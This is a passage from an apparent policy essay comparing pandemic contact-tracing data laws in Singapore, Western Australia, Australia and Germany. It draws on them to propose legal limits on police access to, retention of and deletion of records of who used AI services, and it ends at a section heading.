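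Subsection (6) gives all these rules priority over any other written law. The ministers' assurances in 2020 had no such priority. Home affairs minister K. Shanmugam told Parliament in January 2021 that police could seek any information "not excluded by some other written law", as quoted in The Online Citizen's *TraceTogether data may be produced in court if relevant to case* (2021), and subsection (6) made section 82 such a law.

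The last three subsections cover a person's access to their own data, deletion of the data once the systems are no longer needed for the pandemic, and agencies' continued freedom to produce anonymised data. The bill does not protect records outside the government's systems, and its explanatory statement gives the examples of a handwritten visitor log and a company's own check-in system for employees. Police could therefore still use their ordinary powers to obtain a restaurant's paper list.

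### Sylvia Lim's objections and the government's answers

The opposition Workers' Party supported the bill but criticised it. Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, said that one minister's oversight could explain only that minister's statements, and asked why nobody in the government had corrected the assurances for months.

Lim also thought the seven categories were too loose, because the bill describes kinds of crime instead of naming sections of the criminal law. Rape and assault by penetration appear after the words "such as", so Lim asked whether the category also included other sexual assaults on mentally disabled victims. Some riots might qualify and others not, depending on how badly someone was hurt. Tan replied that Singapore's Extradition Act also lists offences by category, and that only rape and sexual assault with penetration would count. Tan gave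 this narrower reading in a ministerial speech, but the bill still said "such as".

Lim argued that the investigator should not decide alone whether a case falls within a category. Tan described several checks, all by the police or the government. An officer of at least inspector rank would have to request the data, where the Code normally allows a sergeant to do so, and the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve the request. The agency holding the data could not lawfully release it for a lesser offence, and police would log each officer who opened it. The rank requirement and the internal approval are not in section 82, so police could relax them without going to Parliament.

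Lim asked whether defendants could get the data too, since a proximity record might show that a suspect was nowhere near the victim. Phones and tokens deleted their data after 25 days, often before a defence lawyer had taken on the case. Tan's speech did not address this. Subsection (7) preserves any right of access a defendant already has but does not create one.

Tan said that if prosecutors bring a serious charge and a minor one in the same trial, they cannot feasibly keep the data out of the minor one, which is a further gap. In separate trials they may use it only for the serious charge. When Lim pointed out that Australia had barred its police from such data, Tan replied that every country is different and that Singapore valued the safety its own approach had produced.

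### Police access to SafeWA

When Western Australia launched its check-in app, SafeWA, in November 2020, the state's premier, Mark McGowan, promised on Facebook that only authorised contact tracers in the health department could see the data. Morris and Bunn point out that the app's original privacy policy was less strict, since it let the department disclose data to anyone it was legally obliged to give information to.

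On 12 December 2020, a week after check-in became compulsory, a gunman killed Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, at the Perth Motorplex. Two days later police got an order for check-in data, reportedly to find "mainly potential witnesses". On 23 December WA Health gave them the details of 1,639 check-ins at the venue.

By late May 2021, police had applied for SafeWA data seven times, six times through orders issued by justices of the peace and once by request. WA Health supplied data for three of the applications, covering more than 2,400 people in all, but not for the other four. According to ZDNet, the three were made on 14 December, 24 December and 10 March. Besides the murder, the seven applications concerned a stabbing, a possible quarantine breach and an assault that left someone with a cut lip.

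The orders relied on a power to obtain business records. Morris and Bunn question whether a health department's list of visitors is a business record, but the state's lawyers advised that it was. Ignoring such an order without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Another law already stopped prosecutors from using information given under a check-in order as evidence against the person who gave it, except in a prosecution for giving false information. It did not stop police from using the information to find suspects or witnesses.

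The head of the health department warned the police commissioner, Chris Dawson, in March that police access to check-in data could undermine public confidence. McGowan learned of the access in April and asked police to stop. Dawson, who had issued the order that made check-in compulsory, refused. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* reported that he argued officers may lawfully obtain any information unless a law expressly forbids it. Dawson said the app's terms had allowed disclosure for lawful reasons and that police had obtained data only twice out of 249 million transactions. The Auditor General later counted three occasions.

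Police ran the G2G Pass, the state's travel permit system, so they could use its data without asking anyone. They did so in more than a dozen investigations, including some into drug offences and a breached restraining order. This is a good reason not to let police run an AI access register, even if the law strictly limits its use.

### Western Australia's law of June 2021

The public learned about the police access in June 2021, and the Parliament of Western Australia passed a law within two days of its introduction. The law, *Protection of Information* (2021), limits the use of check-in data to contact tracing and closely related purposes. It covers paper lists as well as SafeWA and, unlike Singapore's law, has no exception for murder. Police may use the data only to investigate offences connected with the register, such as giving a false name when checking in.

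Under the Act's ban, "use" includes possessing the information, seizing it and requiring someone to produce it, so an investigator cannot argue that collecting the data is allowed. The Act overrides any inconsistent state law, and courts may not admit the data in other criminal or civil cases. An individual who misuses the data faces up to three years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to A$250,000. If a company breaks the law, any officer who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this is also guilty.

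The Act applied to data collected since 5 December 2020, but police could still use data they had already obtained under an order for its original purpose. They could therefore still use the 1,639 check-ins from the Motorplex. Martin's killer pleaded guilty that September, so there was no trial to show whether the check-ins had helped.

### COVIDSafe's protection from launch

Western Australia could have copied Australia's national government, which had legal protection in place when it launched the proximity app COVIDSafe in April 2020. An emergency determination by the health minister allowed the app's data to be used only for contact tracing and upkeep of the system. Under the law that authorised it, the determination overrode every other Australian law, including police powers. A later minister could have repealed the determination at any time, a weakness that the Parliament of Australia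 noted in its account of the measure.

Three weeks later, the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020) took its place. Anyone who collects, uses or discloses the app's data without permission can go to prison for five years. Law enforcement may use the data only to investigate breaches of these rules. The Act overrides any other law that would permit a prohibited use. A later act can make an exception only by saying so expressly, so a broadly worded police bill would not be enough.

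The Act also made it an offence to force anyone to use the app, or to refuse them a job or entry to a shop for not having it. The government could not appoint a police force or an intelligence agency to run the database. The health minister and the privacy commissioner each had to report on the system every six months, so misuse was more likely to be discovered than in Western Australia, where it took an audit to reveal it.

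But the Act protected only COVIDSafe, and state check-in apps had no equivalent protection. In December 2020 the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf, whom Morris and Bunn cite, called the state apps' data a "honey pot" for police. Police in Western Australia obtained the Motorplex data that same month.

### The Mainz case

Germany's infection law limited the purposes for which check-in data could be used, but police obtained some for a criminal investigation anyway. In November 2021, a man suffered fatal head injuries in a fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, police and prosecutors asked the local health office for the restaurant's check-ins from the Luca app. They received the data of 21 people and questioned them.

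Luca's encryption required the venue and the health office to act together to release data, and in Mainz both did so after investigators went to the health office rather than the company. Encryption can enforce this joint step, but it cannot verify the purpose of the request. The company behind Luca said that it had not known about the incident (The National, *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*, 2022) and that it often received police requests and routinely refused them (DW, *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app*, 2022).

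The state's data protection commissioner considered it clear that, since November 2020, the law had allowed contact data to be used only for contact tracing. The commissioner's press release, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022), reported that the authorities involved had admitted the access was not permitted.

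Two months later, the chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz reviewed the file and disagreed, concluding that the access had been lawful, as the state's justice minister reported in Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 24. März 2022* (2022). The minister would give the reasons only in a closed session. In three other cases, investigators had taken paper contact lists while looking into two attempted killings and a series of thefts by a gang. The office weighed visitors' privacy against the public interest in solving serious crimes and found the access lawful in all three. In a fourth case, police had used a contact slip to identify a customer who insulted a waitress in sexual terms. The office agreed that investigators could not use that data.

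These prosecutors had in effect read an exception for serious crime into a law that did not contain one. Soon after the federal rule came into force, Niedernhuber (2020) observed in *Die Verwendung von Corona-Gästelisten zur Strafverfolgung* that restaurants had often assured guests that their details would be used only for contact tracing. Guests who knew the new rule would have had even more reason to believe that assurance.

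### The wording that binds police

A promise by a minister or a company does not change what an investigator may lawfully demand. A privacy policy can even help the investigator, as SafeWA's did, because most policies allow disclosures that the law requires. A purpose limit in a statute protects the records better, but the Mainz case suggests that prosecutors may still weigh the limit against their general powers if the statute does not mention those powers.

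Western Australia's Act and the COVIDSafe law left much less room for that argument. Both state that they override other laws, and both make misuse punishable by prison. Western Australia's Act also keeps the data out of court, which removes much of the reason to seek it. Singapore's section 82 has an override and a criminal penalty, but it deliberately lets police use the data to investigate serious offences and has no rule on what a court should do with data that police obtained unlawfully.

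### Whether police should get the data in a murder case

Balakrishnan argued that it was not reasonable to deny police a whole class of data when lives were at stake. He later said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit their work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). Alex Yam, another member of the ruling party, compared refusing the data to "ignoring a bloody knife" at a crime scene, according to Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021). Tan asked members to imagine that police were trying to stop a second terrorist attack and could use proximity data to find the rest of the group.

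The argument for letting police use check-in records is hard to dismiss. Police can search a murder victim's home, read a suspect's bank statements and ask a phone company for location data, all of which may reveal more than a list of people who entered a racing venue. A murder victim's family would reasonably ask why a visitors' list deserves more protection than a medical file.

Unlike physical evidence such as a knife, a check-in record exists only because the state made people create it, on terms the state announced. If police can revise those terms after each serious crime, people will trust the next emergency register less from the start. Workers' Party member Gerald Giam made a similar point in the Singapore debate, predicting that people would use TraceTogether less.

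There is little sign that the revelations reduced participation. In Singapore, participation was 78% when Balakrishnan spoke on 5 January and above 80% by 1 February. An ABC News report that Morris and Bunn cite found that the June revelations did not affect check-ins in Western Australia. This is weak evidence about trust, because check-in was compulsory in Western Australia and Singapore soon required the app or token at the door.

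The benefit to police also appears to have been small. Singapore's police made one request before the law, and it produced nothing useful. *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* (Shanmugam, 2021) states that police did not access contact tracing data from February to August 2021, although the exception for serious offences was in force. That could mean that the safeguards worked or that the data was seldom worth requesting. The ministers' case for access rested mainly on hypothetical examples.

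For a contact tracing register, Western Australia's complete bar therefore seems the better choice. Contact tracing did not depend on police having access to the records, and little harm from denying them access has been documented. An AI access register cannot copy this rule, because its purpose is to help investigators. It needs something closer to Singapore's list of serious offences, with tighter definitions and an outside decision-maker.

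### Demands for AI users' data

AI access records today are in much the same legal position as SafeWA's data before June 2021. A provider can promise to keep them private, but it must still obey a valid court order to disclose them.

In the United States, the main law on customer data held by online services is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally requires investigators to get a warrant from a judge for the contents of messages. They can get a customer's name, address, payment details and session times with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval. If courts treat a chatbot service like an email provider, a subpoena would be enough for almost everything in an access record that leaves out prompts, so omitting them would make the record less intrusive but easier for the government to obtain.

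The same Act stops email providers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants but lets them give other customer records to anyone outside government. A husband in a custody dispute could therefore ask a court for the dates on which his wife used a counselling chatbot. Section 82 does not cover such a case because it was written to restrain officials.

Investigators have begun to use these powers. The US Department of Homeland Security obtained a warrant, which became public in October 2025, for data on a ChatGPT user whom it suspected of running child abuse websites. The suspect had described some prompts to an undercover agent, and the warrant required OpenAI to identify the account that had entered them. OpenAI could do so only because it stored prompts. It could not have identified the account from access records, which contain no prompt text, although such records could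 confirm when a known suspect had been online.

OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts, or roughly two per request. The single order about the Motorplex yielded 1,639 check-ins. An order for everyone who used a model in a given hour would be more like the Motorplex order, and on a popular service it could cover millions of people.

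Civil courts can also demand large amounts of data. In the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted to see whether the chatbot had reproduced their articles. The users were not parties to the case and are unlikely to have expected this use of their conversations. The court also ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

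Companies sometimes give data to police without an order. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers could refer a user to police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Such referrals are based on content, but the officer who receives one needs the user's name, and the access record may be the quickest way to get it.

Companies can also reuse the data they collect. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train models on consumers' chats unless they opted out. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements in most countries. An access record contains no conversation, but it could still be valuable to advertisers. For example, someone who opens a debt advice chatbot at 3 a.m. every night is probably worried about money. European Union data protection law restricts such reuse, but lets national laws make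 exceptions for criminal investigations.

### A statutory bar for AI access records

A law for AI access records could follow the structure of section 82 and borrow from the two Australian laws where section 82 is weak. The clauses below are a sketch based on those statutes.

| Section 82 | Equivalent clause for AI access records | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Government agencies may use the data only for contact tracing | Anyone who holds a record may use it only to trace a listed severe harm or to maintain the register. Training, advertising, credit scoring and staff discipline are prohibited | Companies would hold most of the records |
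| (2) Police may obtain data only for seven categories of serious offence | Investigators may obtain a record only for offences listed by section number, after a judge has confirmed that the case qualifies | Lim's objections to loose categories and to investigators judging their own cases |
| (3) Other officials may not demand the data | The same, with private litigants included | Civil courts can order companies to disclose user data |
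| (4) A person may refuse an unlawful order | A company must refuse, and faces no penalty for doing so | A company may prefer to please a government that is also its customer or regulator |
| (5) Misuse carries a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both | Prison for individuals, fines linked to turnover for companies, and liability for managers who fail to prevent misuse | S$20,000 would not deter a large company |
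| (6) The section overrides other written laws | The same, and a later law can make an exception only by naming this one | The COVIDSafe law's protection against accidental repeal |
| (7) People keep any right to their own data | Users may see their own records and any release of them, and defendants may use records that could clear them | Lim's unanswered question about the defence |
| (8) Agencies delete the data when the pandemic no longer requires it | Each record has a fixed deletion date | AI misuse has no declared end |
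| (9) Making data anonymous does not count as using it | Holders may publish totals, but not individual sessions with the names removed | Session times can identify a person |
| No equivalent | Courts may not admit a record that someone obtained or used in breach of these rules | Western Australia's rule, narrowed to allow lawful investigations |
| No equivalent | Holders report every six months on the orders they received, refused and obeyed | The COVIDSafe law's reporting duty |

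The clause on offences would be the hardest to write. A list of named crimes, such as attacks on power networks or attempts to make biological weapons, would miss new kinds of harm. A general phrase such as "serious harm caused with AI" would soon cover ordinary fraud, since fraudsters use chatbots. Singapore chose general categories and said it had to leave out offences that members of parliament wanted police to investigate with the data, including sexual molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. An AI law would face the same pressure to add offences after every shocking case. Requiring parliament to vote on each addition would at least make the expansion public.

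Clause (2) would also need to limit how many people an order could cover. Otherwise, a judge could correctly confirm that someone had attacked a power network and still approve the release of every account active that afternoon. The Motorplex order concerned a real murder, but nearly all the visitors it exposed had only been in the same place as the victim.

The records companies already keep leave an even larger gap. Western Australia's Act does not protect information that a business would have collected anyway for other purposes. If an AI law had the same exemption, a detective who could not open the access register could ask the provider for its billing log, which contains the account number and the time. Restricting access to the register alone would protect only the information it adds to those records, mainly the link to a verified name and the shared session number that connects entries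 from different companies.

Lawmakers could close this gap by extending the ban to any log that shows who used an AI service and when. But police already use account records from online services to investigate fraud, stalking and child abuse, and a broad ban would take away some of that evidence. A narrower law could leave ordinary account logs under existing rules and forbid companies from combining them with the register. Investigators would keep their current access without gaining a way to trace a user from the provider through the cloud platform to the hospital.

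Even the broad version would bind only the country that passed it. If a Singaporean hospital used an American model, a Singaporean law could stop local police from demanding the hospital's entries, but it could not stop a US court from ordering the provider to produce its own entries. A provider subject to conflicting laws would have to break one of them. Storing users' identities only with the deployer would limit the harm, because the US court would get a customer code for the hospital and not a nurse's name.

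## How long records are kept and how they are deleted

A retention period is how long a record may be kept before its holder must delete it. Check-in registers could have short retention periods because the incubation period of COVID-19, the time between infection and the first symptoms, limited how far back a contact tracer had to look. AI misuse has no such limit, since a power company might find malicious software a week or two years after an attacker wrote it with a chatbot's help.

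### Why contact tracers needed only a few weeks

Venues in England kept lists of staff, customers and visitors for 21 days. According to Visit Kent's *Maintaining records of staff, customers and visitors for NHS Test and Trace* (2020), this allowed up to 14 days for incubation and seven for testing and tracing. Someone infected in a restaurant on 1 March might not feel ill until 15 March, and testing and tracing could take until 22 March. After that, the restaurant's list for 1 March was unlikely to help anyone. Tower Hamlets Council's *Test and trace* gave venues in east London the same explanation and an instruction to collect no additional data.

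| Register | Where the record was | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| England, venue lists | Venue | 21 days |
| Singapore, SafeEntry | Government server | 25 days |
| Western Australia, SafeWA and paper lists | Cloud server or venue | 28 days |
| South Australia, COVID-SAfe Check-In | Government server | 28 days, plus up to seven to finish deleting |
| New Zealand, NZ COVID Tracer | Visitor's phone | 31 days at launch, later 60 |

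The Singapore figure comes from an infographic by Smart Nation Singapore. For New Zealand, Scoop's *NZ COVID Tracer App Released To Support Contact Tracing* gave the period at launch, and Mondaq's *Mandatory contact tracing and privacy* gave the longer one. The virus's incubation period did not differ between countries, so the differences mostly reflect how much margin each government wanted. New Zealand could allow a longer period because the diary stayed on the visitor's phone, and officials saw it only if the visitor chose to share it. Keeping sixty days of everyone's movements on a government server would have been far more intrusive. The New Zealand app deleted its Bluetooth keys after 14 days.

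SafeEntry used rolling deletion, in which each record expires on its own date. A check-in from 1 March was deleted around 26 March, so the server held only about the last 25 days of records. South Australia also deleted check-ins automatically in a similar way. The state Auditor-General's *COVID-SAfe Check-In review* (2021) reported more than two million check-ins a day by July 2021. At that rate, the database would hold about 56 million check-ins at any time. Without deletion, it would grow by about 730 million a year.

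The legal force of these periods varied. South Australia told the public in December 2020 that it would delete check-ins every 28 days, but did not add this duty to its emergency rules until April 2021. A stricter Act, passed by the Parliament of Western Australia in June 2021, required anyone responsible for a check-in record to destroy it as soon as practicable after 28 days, so that nobody could retrieve the information. Failure to do so carried up to 12 months in prison and a fine of A$20,000. The Act overrode the state's archive law. For existing records, the 28 days restarted on 22 June 2021, so a paper list from the previous December could be kept under the Act until 19 July.

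### When Singapore finished deleting its data

Section 82(8) of Singapore's law covers deletion when a whole contact tracing system ends. The section does not mention 25 days. Under the bill that Parliament passed, once a minister decides that a system is no longer needed, the agency running it must stop collecting data and delete what it holds as soon as reasonably practicable. This duty extends to copies that public agencies took for contact tracing, and it overrides a section of the National Library Board Act, which governs public archives.

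Some sources date the deletion to February 2023 and others to February 2024, because Singapore's government did it in two steps. According to the health minister (Ong, 2023), it dropped the last SafeEntry requirements in October 2022. Rolling deletion after 25 days should have removed the last compulsory check-ins by late November. But on 9 February 2023, the Ministry of Health (2023) announced that it had deleted all identifiable TraceTogether and SafeEntry data from its servers and databases. This suggests that the ministry had kept copies outside the 25-day cycle, since otherwise it would have had little left to delete.

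The government still kept registration details, such as names, mobile numbers and business registration numbers, so that it could quickly restart the systems, which Ong called dormant, if a dangerous variant appeared. A year later, it gave up these details too. It set 5 January 2024 as the date under subsection (8), and MDDI reported that all the data, including the registration details, had been deleted as of 1 February 2024, more than 15 months after the last compulsory check-in.

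The one exception was the TraceTogether data that police kept from the May 2020 murder case. Subsection (8) does not appear to cover this data, because the clause on copies applies only to copies used for contact tracing. The exception concerns proximity data, so no SafeEntry check-ins should remain.

The government's statement is the only evidence the public has that the data was deleted. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for a published audit of the deletion. Even an auditor would find it hard to rule out every copy, because an emptied database looks the same whether or not someone copied the data first.

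### Copies outside the register

Rolling deletion removes records only from the system it runs in. ZDNet reported from the first audit that SafeWA's contractor had a process for deleting check-ins after 28 days, but that WA Health could indefinitely keep those relevant to a positive case or a close contact. The department's case database, PHOCUS, drew on SafeWA and could also take in flight manifests, transit card data, businesses' customer records and security camera footage, according to ZDNet's *WA Health*.

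By March 2022, PHOCUS held information about 128,600 people who had tested positive, 41,400 contacts and 50,400 travellers. The Western Australian Auditor General found that WA Health stored this information indefinitely and had told the public little about it. A gym member could read that SafeWA deleted check-ins after 28 days while their own check-in remained in a case file with their test results and medical history. Indefinite storage appears to conflict with the 2021 Act, which lets officials keep a check-in for longer while it is needed for contact tracing but then requires them to destroy it.

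Other pandemic records never had a short retention period. Data from the G2G Pass, Western Australia's travel permit, fell under a 25-year archive rule. Someone who flew into Perth in 2021 and ate at a restaurant that evening could leave a check-in record that lasted four weeks and a travel record that lasted until 2046. Retention also varied among paper forms. The Western Australian Government's *Retention and Disposal of COVID-19 Information* gives a 28-day limit for check-in lists, but puts COVID-19 health declarations under the general disposal rules for government records.

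Between March and June 2021, South Australia's auditors confirmed that the automatic process removed old check-ins from the live database. Files that the health department, SA Health, collected through an encrypted portal disappeared from the portal after three days. But the Department of the Premier and Cabinet, which ran the register, kept its backups indefinitely because its security accreditation required this.

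The department told the auditors that restoring a backup would require several people on site and would immediately remove any data older than 28 days. It planned to destroy the backups once the state no longer needed contact tracing. The auditors recommended writing the removal step into the restoration procedure. The department agreed and added a check that no old data remained afterwards.

SA Health also intended to keep every check-in it received indefinitely, under a health records law. But the state's records authority had decided that agencies should destroy check-ins once they were no longer needed for contact tracing, and at the latest when the pandemic period ended. SA Health's copies were also less well protected. Of the 480 users of its contact database, 250, including 23 administrators, had access they should not have had. South Australia's Auditor-General still judged the controls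 reasonable overall, and asked SA Health to review the conflicting rules and tell the public how long it kept the data.

Quick deletion also limited what the auditors could check. SA Health sometimes asked for attendance figures from high-risk events, and said that these requests involved no personal details. The auditors could not verify this because the portal had already deleted the files. An AI access register should therefore keep its log of each time records are opened for longer than the records, and leave users' names out of that log.

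### Destroying keys as well as records

An AI access register would need backups too. The operator could encrypt each day's entries under a separate key, keep the keys out of the backups, and destroy the key for 1 March when that day's entries expire. This technique, called crypto-shredding, makes every encrypted copy of the entries unreadable, including those on backup disks.

The shared key that protects users' identities could work in the same way. The five key holders could create a new key each month and destroy their old shares when the retention period ends. Opening a record takes three shares, so once any three holders have destroyed theirs, nobody can open that month's identities, even if the other two keep their shares. If three holders secretly kept their shares, they could still open all of that month's identities, which is another reason to keep the shares in tamper-resistant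 devices.

Destroying a key does not delete a name that someone has already decrypted and copied into a case file, much as check-ins ended up in PHOCUS. The duty to delete therefore has to cover copies too. Western Australia's Act does this, at least in its wording, by defining a check-in record as any record of the information, whoever holds it.

### How long AI companies keep their logs

Most published retention periods are for content logs. Ansari, using vendor documentation from May 2026, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Customers can have their content excluded from these logs if OpenAI approves. The zero data retention option also turns off the storage of responses. This option covers what customers write and receive, but OpenAI still has to know how much each account used to bill for it.

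Google keeps abuse-monitoring records for 90 days under its standard tier and for 60 days under a separate tier for models such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The models with more potential for misuse have the shorter retention period, whereas an incident register would need to keep their records longer. For other companies' models on its platform, Google can also write requests and responses to a database that the customer owns. The customer controls that copy and could keep it for years after Google deletes its own.

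Under the consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, it would keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. If its systems flagged a chat as breaking its rules, it could keep the chat for up to two years and the chat's safety scores for up to seven.

Companies generally keep billing and account data longer than conversations because tax and accounting rules require it. A provider may therefore delete a conversation after 30 days and still be able to show, years later, that the account was active on the day of the conversation.

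The pandemic laws set a maximum retention period, whereas the EU AI Act sets a minimum. Logs from systems in its high-risk category must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A hospital using triage software therefore could not normally delete the logs after 28 days, but it also could not keep nurses' names in them for longer than their purpose required.

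### The court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A court can order a company to keep records beyond their normal retention period. In the New York Times copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers feared that deleted chats might contain evidence for their case.

The order covered chats that users had deleted, temporary chats, and outputs to developers' software, which were normally deleted after 30 days. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the versions for businesses and universities, or developers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people not involved in the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

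The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang formally lifted it on 9 October. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but it had to keep those already saved under the order and keep preserving data from accounts that the publishers had flagged. A user who deleted a chat about a medical problem on 14 May would have expected it to be gone by mid-June, but OpenAI still had it in the autumn.

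Under Western Australia's Act, a court would have much less scope to make a preservation order like this, because the Act makes deletion compulsory and keeps check-in data out of civil cases. A law on AI access records would need similar wording to prevent a lawsuit from delaying deletion. Developers with zero data retention were protected in another way, because OpenAI had not stored their content. That approach would not work for an access register, which has to keep some information for investigators.

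### European rulings on blanket retention

The EU's Court of Justice has been ruling on a similar question since 2014. A 2006 EU directive required telecommunications companies to keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. It excluded the content of calls and messages, so the data resembled access records more than content logs.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck the directive down. The retained data, taken together, could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. It also set the range of retention periods without regard to how useful each kind of data was.

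Two years later, in *Tele2 Sverige*, the court held that national laws could not require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime either, but could require targeted retention, such as for particular groups or places. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a genuine and serious threat to national security. It also let states require companies to keep IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, for as long as strictly necessary to fight serious crime.

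In *SpaceNet* (2022), the EU Court of Justice rejected Germany's blanket retention rule even though it required companies to keep most traffic data for only ten weeks and location data for four. The same year, the court ruled in a case brought by Graham Dwyer, whom an Irish court had convicted of murder partly on phone data. A threat to national security could justify general retention, and Ireland argued that particularly serious crime could too. The court rejected that argument, but Ireland's Supreme Court later upheld Dwyer's conviction.

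The most useful judgment for an AI register is a 2024 ruling on Hadopi, France's former anti-piracy agency, which matched the IP addresses of suspected file sharers to their names. The court accepted general retention of IP addresses even for ordinary offences, provided that companies store them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life.

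These cases concern telecommunications, and it is uncertain how far they would apply to AI services. But a law that made every AI company record every session would look much like the 2006 directive. A law would be more likely to be upheld if it covered only services that could cause severe harm and kept session entries separate from names, as the encrypted design does. The government would also have to justify how long records are kept, which requires some idea of how long misuse goes unnoticed.

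### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that the delay between misuse and discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 days. This means that misuse nobody has noticed yet has the same chance of coming to light each day, however old it is. The probability that a record kept for $R$ days still exists at the moment of discovery is

$$P = 1 - e^{-R/90}.$$

The protein-design service in the earlier example has 20,000 sessions a day, so it holds $20{,}000 \times R$ entries at any time. The third column of the table assumes instead that half of incidents take an average of 10 days to discover and the other half an average of 170 days, which leaves the overall mean unchanged.

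| Retention period | Incidents caught, one mean of 90 days | Incidents caught, half fast and half slow | Entries held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 56% | 0.6 million |
| 90 days | 63% | 71% | 1.8 million |
| 180 days | 86% | 83% | 3.6 million |
| 365 days | 98% | 94% | 7.3 million |

Under the first assumption, keeping records for 180 days instead of 30 adds 3 million entries and catches another 58% of incidents. Extending this to 365 days adds 3.7 million more entries but catches only another 12%. If some incidents are fast and others slow, keeping records for 30 days catches twice as many as under the first assumption, but keeping them for 365 days misses 6% instead of 2%.

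In principle, a regulator could calculate the best period. Let $\lambda$ be the number of incidents a day, $v$ the value of still having the record for one of them, $N$ the number of sessions a day, and $c$ the privacy cost of holding one entry for one day. Under the first assumption, the daily benefit minus the daily cost is

$$\lambda v\,(1 - e^{-R/90}) - cNR,$$

which is greatest when

$$R = 90 \ln \frac{\lambda v}{90\,cN}.$$

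Nobody has good values for $v$ or $c$. But under the formula, doubling the privacy harm per entry shortens the best retention period by $90 \ln 2$, or about 62 days, if the period was originally longer than that. A counselling chatbot should therefore have a shorter period than a protein-design service with the same number of users and incidents.

The 90-day mean is invented, and there seem to be no systematic figures on how long AI misuse takes to discover. Figures for computer break-ins vary widely. The security firm Mandiant reported a median of 11 days before discovery for the intrusions it investigated in 2024, while IBM's 2025 report on data breaches gave an average of 181 days to identify one. The two firms studied different incidents, and a few very long cases raise an average far more than a median. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution, Mandiant's median implies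 that keeping records for 30 days would cover 85% of incidents. IBM's average implies that 30 days would cover 15% and a year would cover 87%.

These percentages also give every incident equal weight. A fraud victim may notice a false payment on the next bank statement, but someone who used a model to help design a pathogen might work for years before releasing it. If records are deleted after one year, they could still be available for nearly all incidents but not for the worst one.

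### Different periods for different services

Providers can limit the number of records they hold by keeping only those from the most dangerous services for a long time. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, 2% of them with a model that has strong hacking or biology skills. If it kept every record for a year, it would hold 365 million. If it kept the 2% for a year and the rest for 30 days, it would hold 36.7 million, about a tenth as many.

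Some fields in a record could also be kept for less time than others. After 90 days, the service could replace the start and end times with the date, which would make it harder to identify someone from the times they were online. But investigators would also find it harder to rule people out. If an attack took place at 14:05, a user who logged in only at 20:00 could no longer use the register to show that they were offline at the time.

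Companies in the same chain need to keep records for the same length of time, because the shortest period limits how long an investigator can trace access through the chain. If the hospital and the provider keep their entries for six months but the cloud platform between them keeps its own for 30 days, an investigator who starts with the provider's entry cannot identify the hospital after 30 days, unless that entry also names it.

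### Freezing single records

An investigator may identify the right session just before its records are due to be deleted. Suppose the power company discovers the attack on day 25 of a 30-day retention period and a judge needs two weeks to decide whether to release the records. A freeze would require the hospital, the platform and the provider to keep their entries for session S-7731 until the judge decides, without showing them to anyone. US law already lets the government require online services to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while it seeks a court order. The Court of Justice has also accepted this kind of freeze for serious crime.

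Freezing prevents records from being deleted during a legal process, but it doesn't help if misuse is discovered after they have been deleted. Suppose the retention period in the earlier exponential example is 90 days and the legal process takes 30. Without freezing, investigators could use the records only for misuse discovered in the first 60 days, or 49% of incidents. Freezing would raise this to the 63% discovered within 90 days.

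An order to keep records past their deletion date has to be narrow. Western Australia's Act let officials hold a check-in past 28 days only while it was needed for contact tracing or as evidence of an offence connected with the register. Venue owners could not use these exceptions. The OpenAI order, by contrast, covered nearly every chat the company would otherwise have deleted. Freezing one hour of the protein-design service's records would cover about 830 sessions if use is spread evenly over the day, and freezing 30 days would cover 600,000.

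A freeze also needs an end date. It could lapse after 90 days unless a judge approves the release. If the case ends in a conviction, the service has good reason to keep the convicted person's entry for as long as they can appeal, since it might help clear them. For the same reason, the service could also keep entries that might point to another suspect, but it should delete the entries of users whom investigators have ruled out.

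## Releasing records to trace an incident

Once a record is frozen, someone has to decide whether to release it, which means disclosing the record or the identity in it to an investigator. Contact tracers could open a check-in register without a judge's approval, and most of the people listed were likely to benefit from being contacted. An investigator who opens an AI access register is usually looking for a suspect, so the procedure has to be stricter.

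### How contact tracers queried a register

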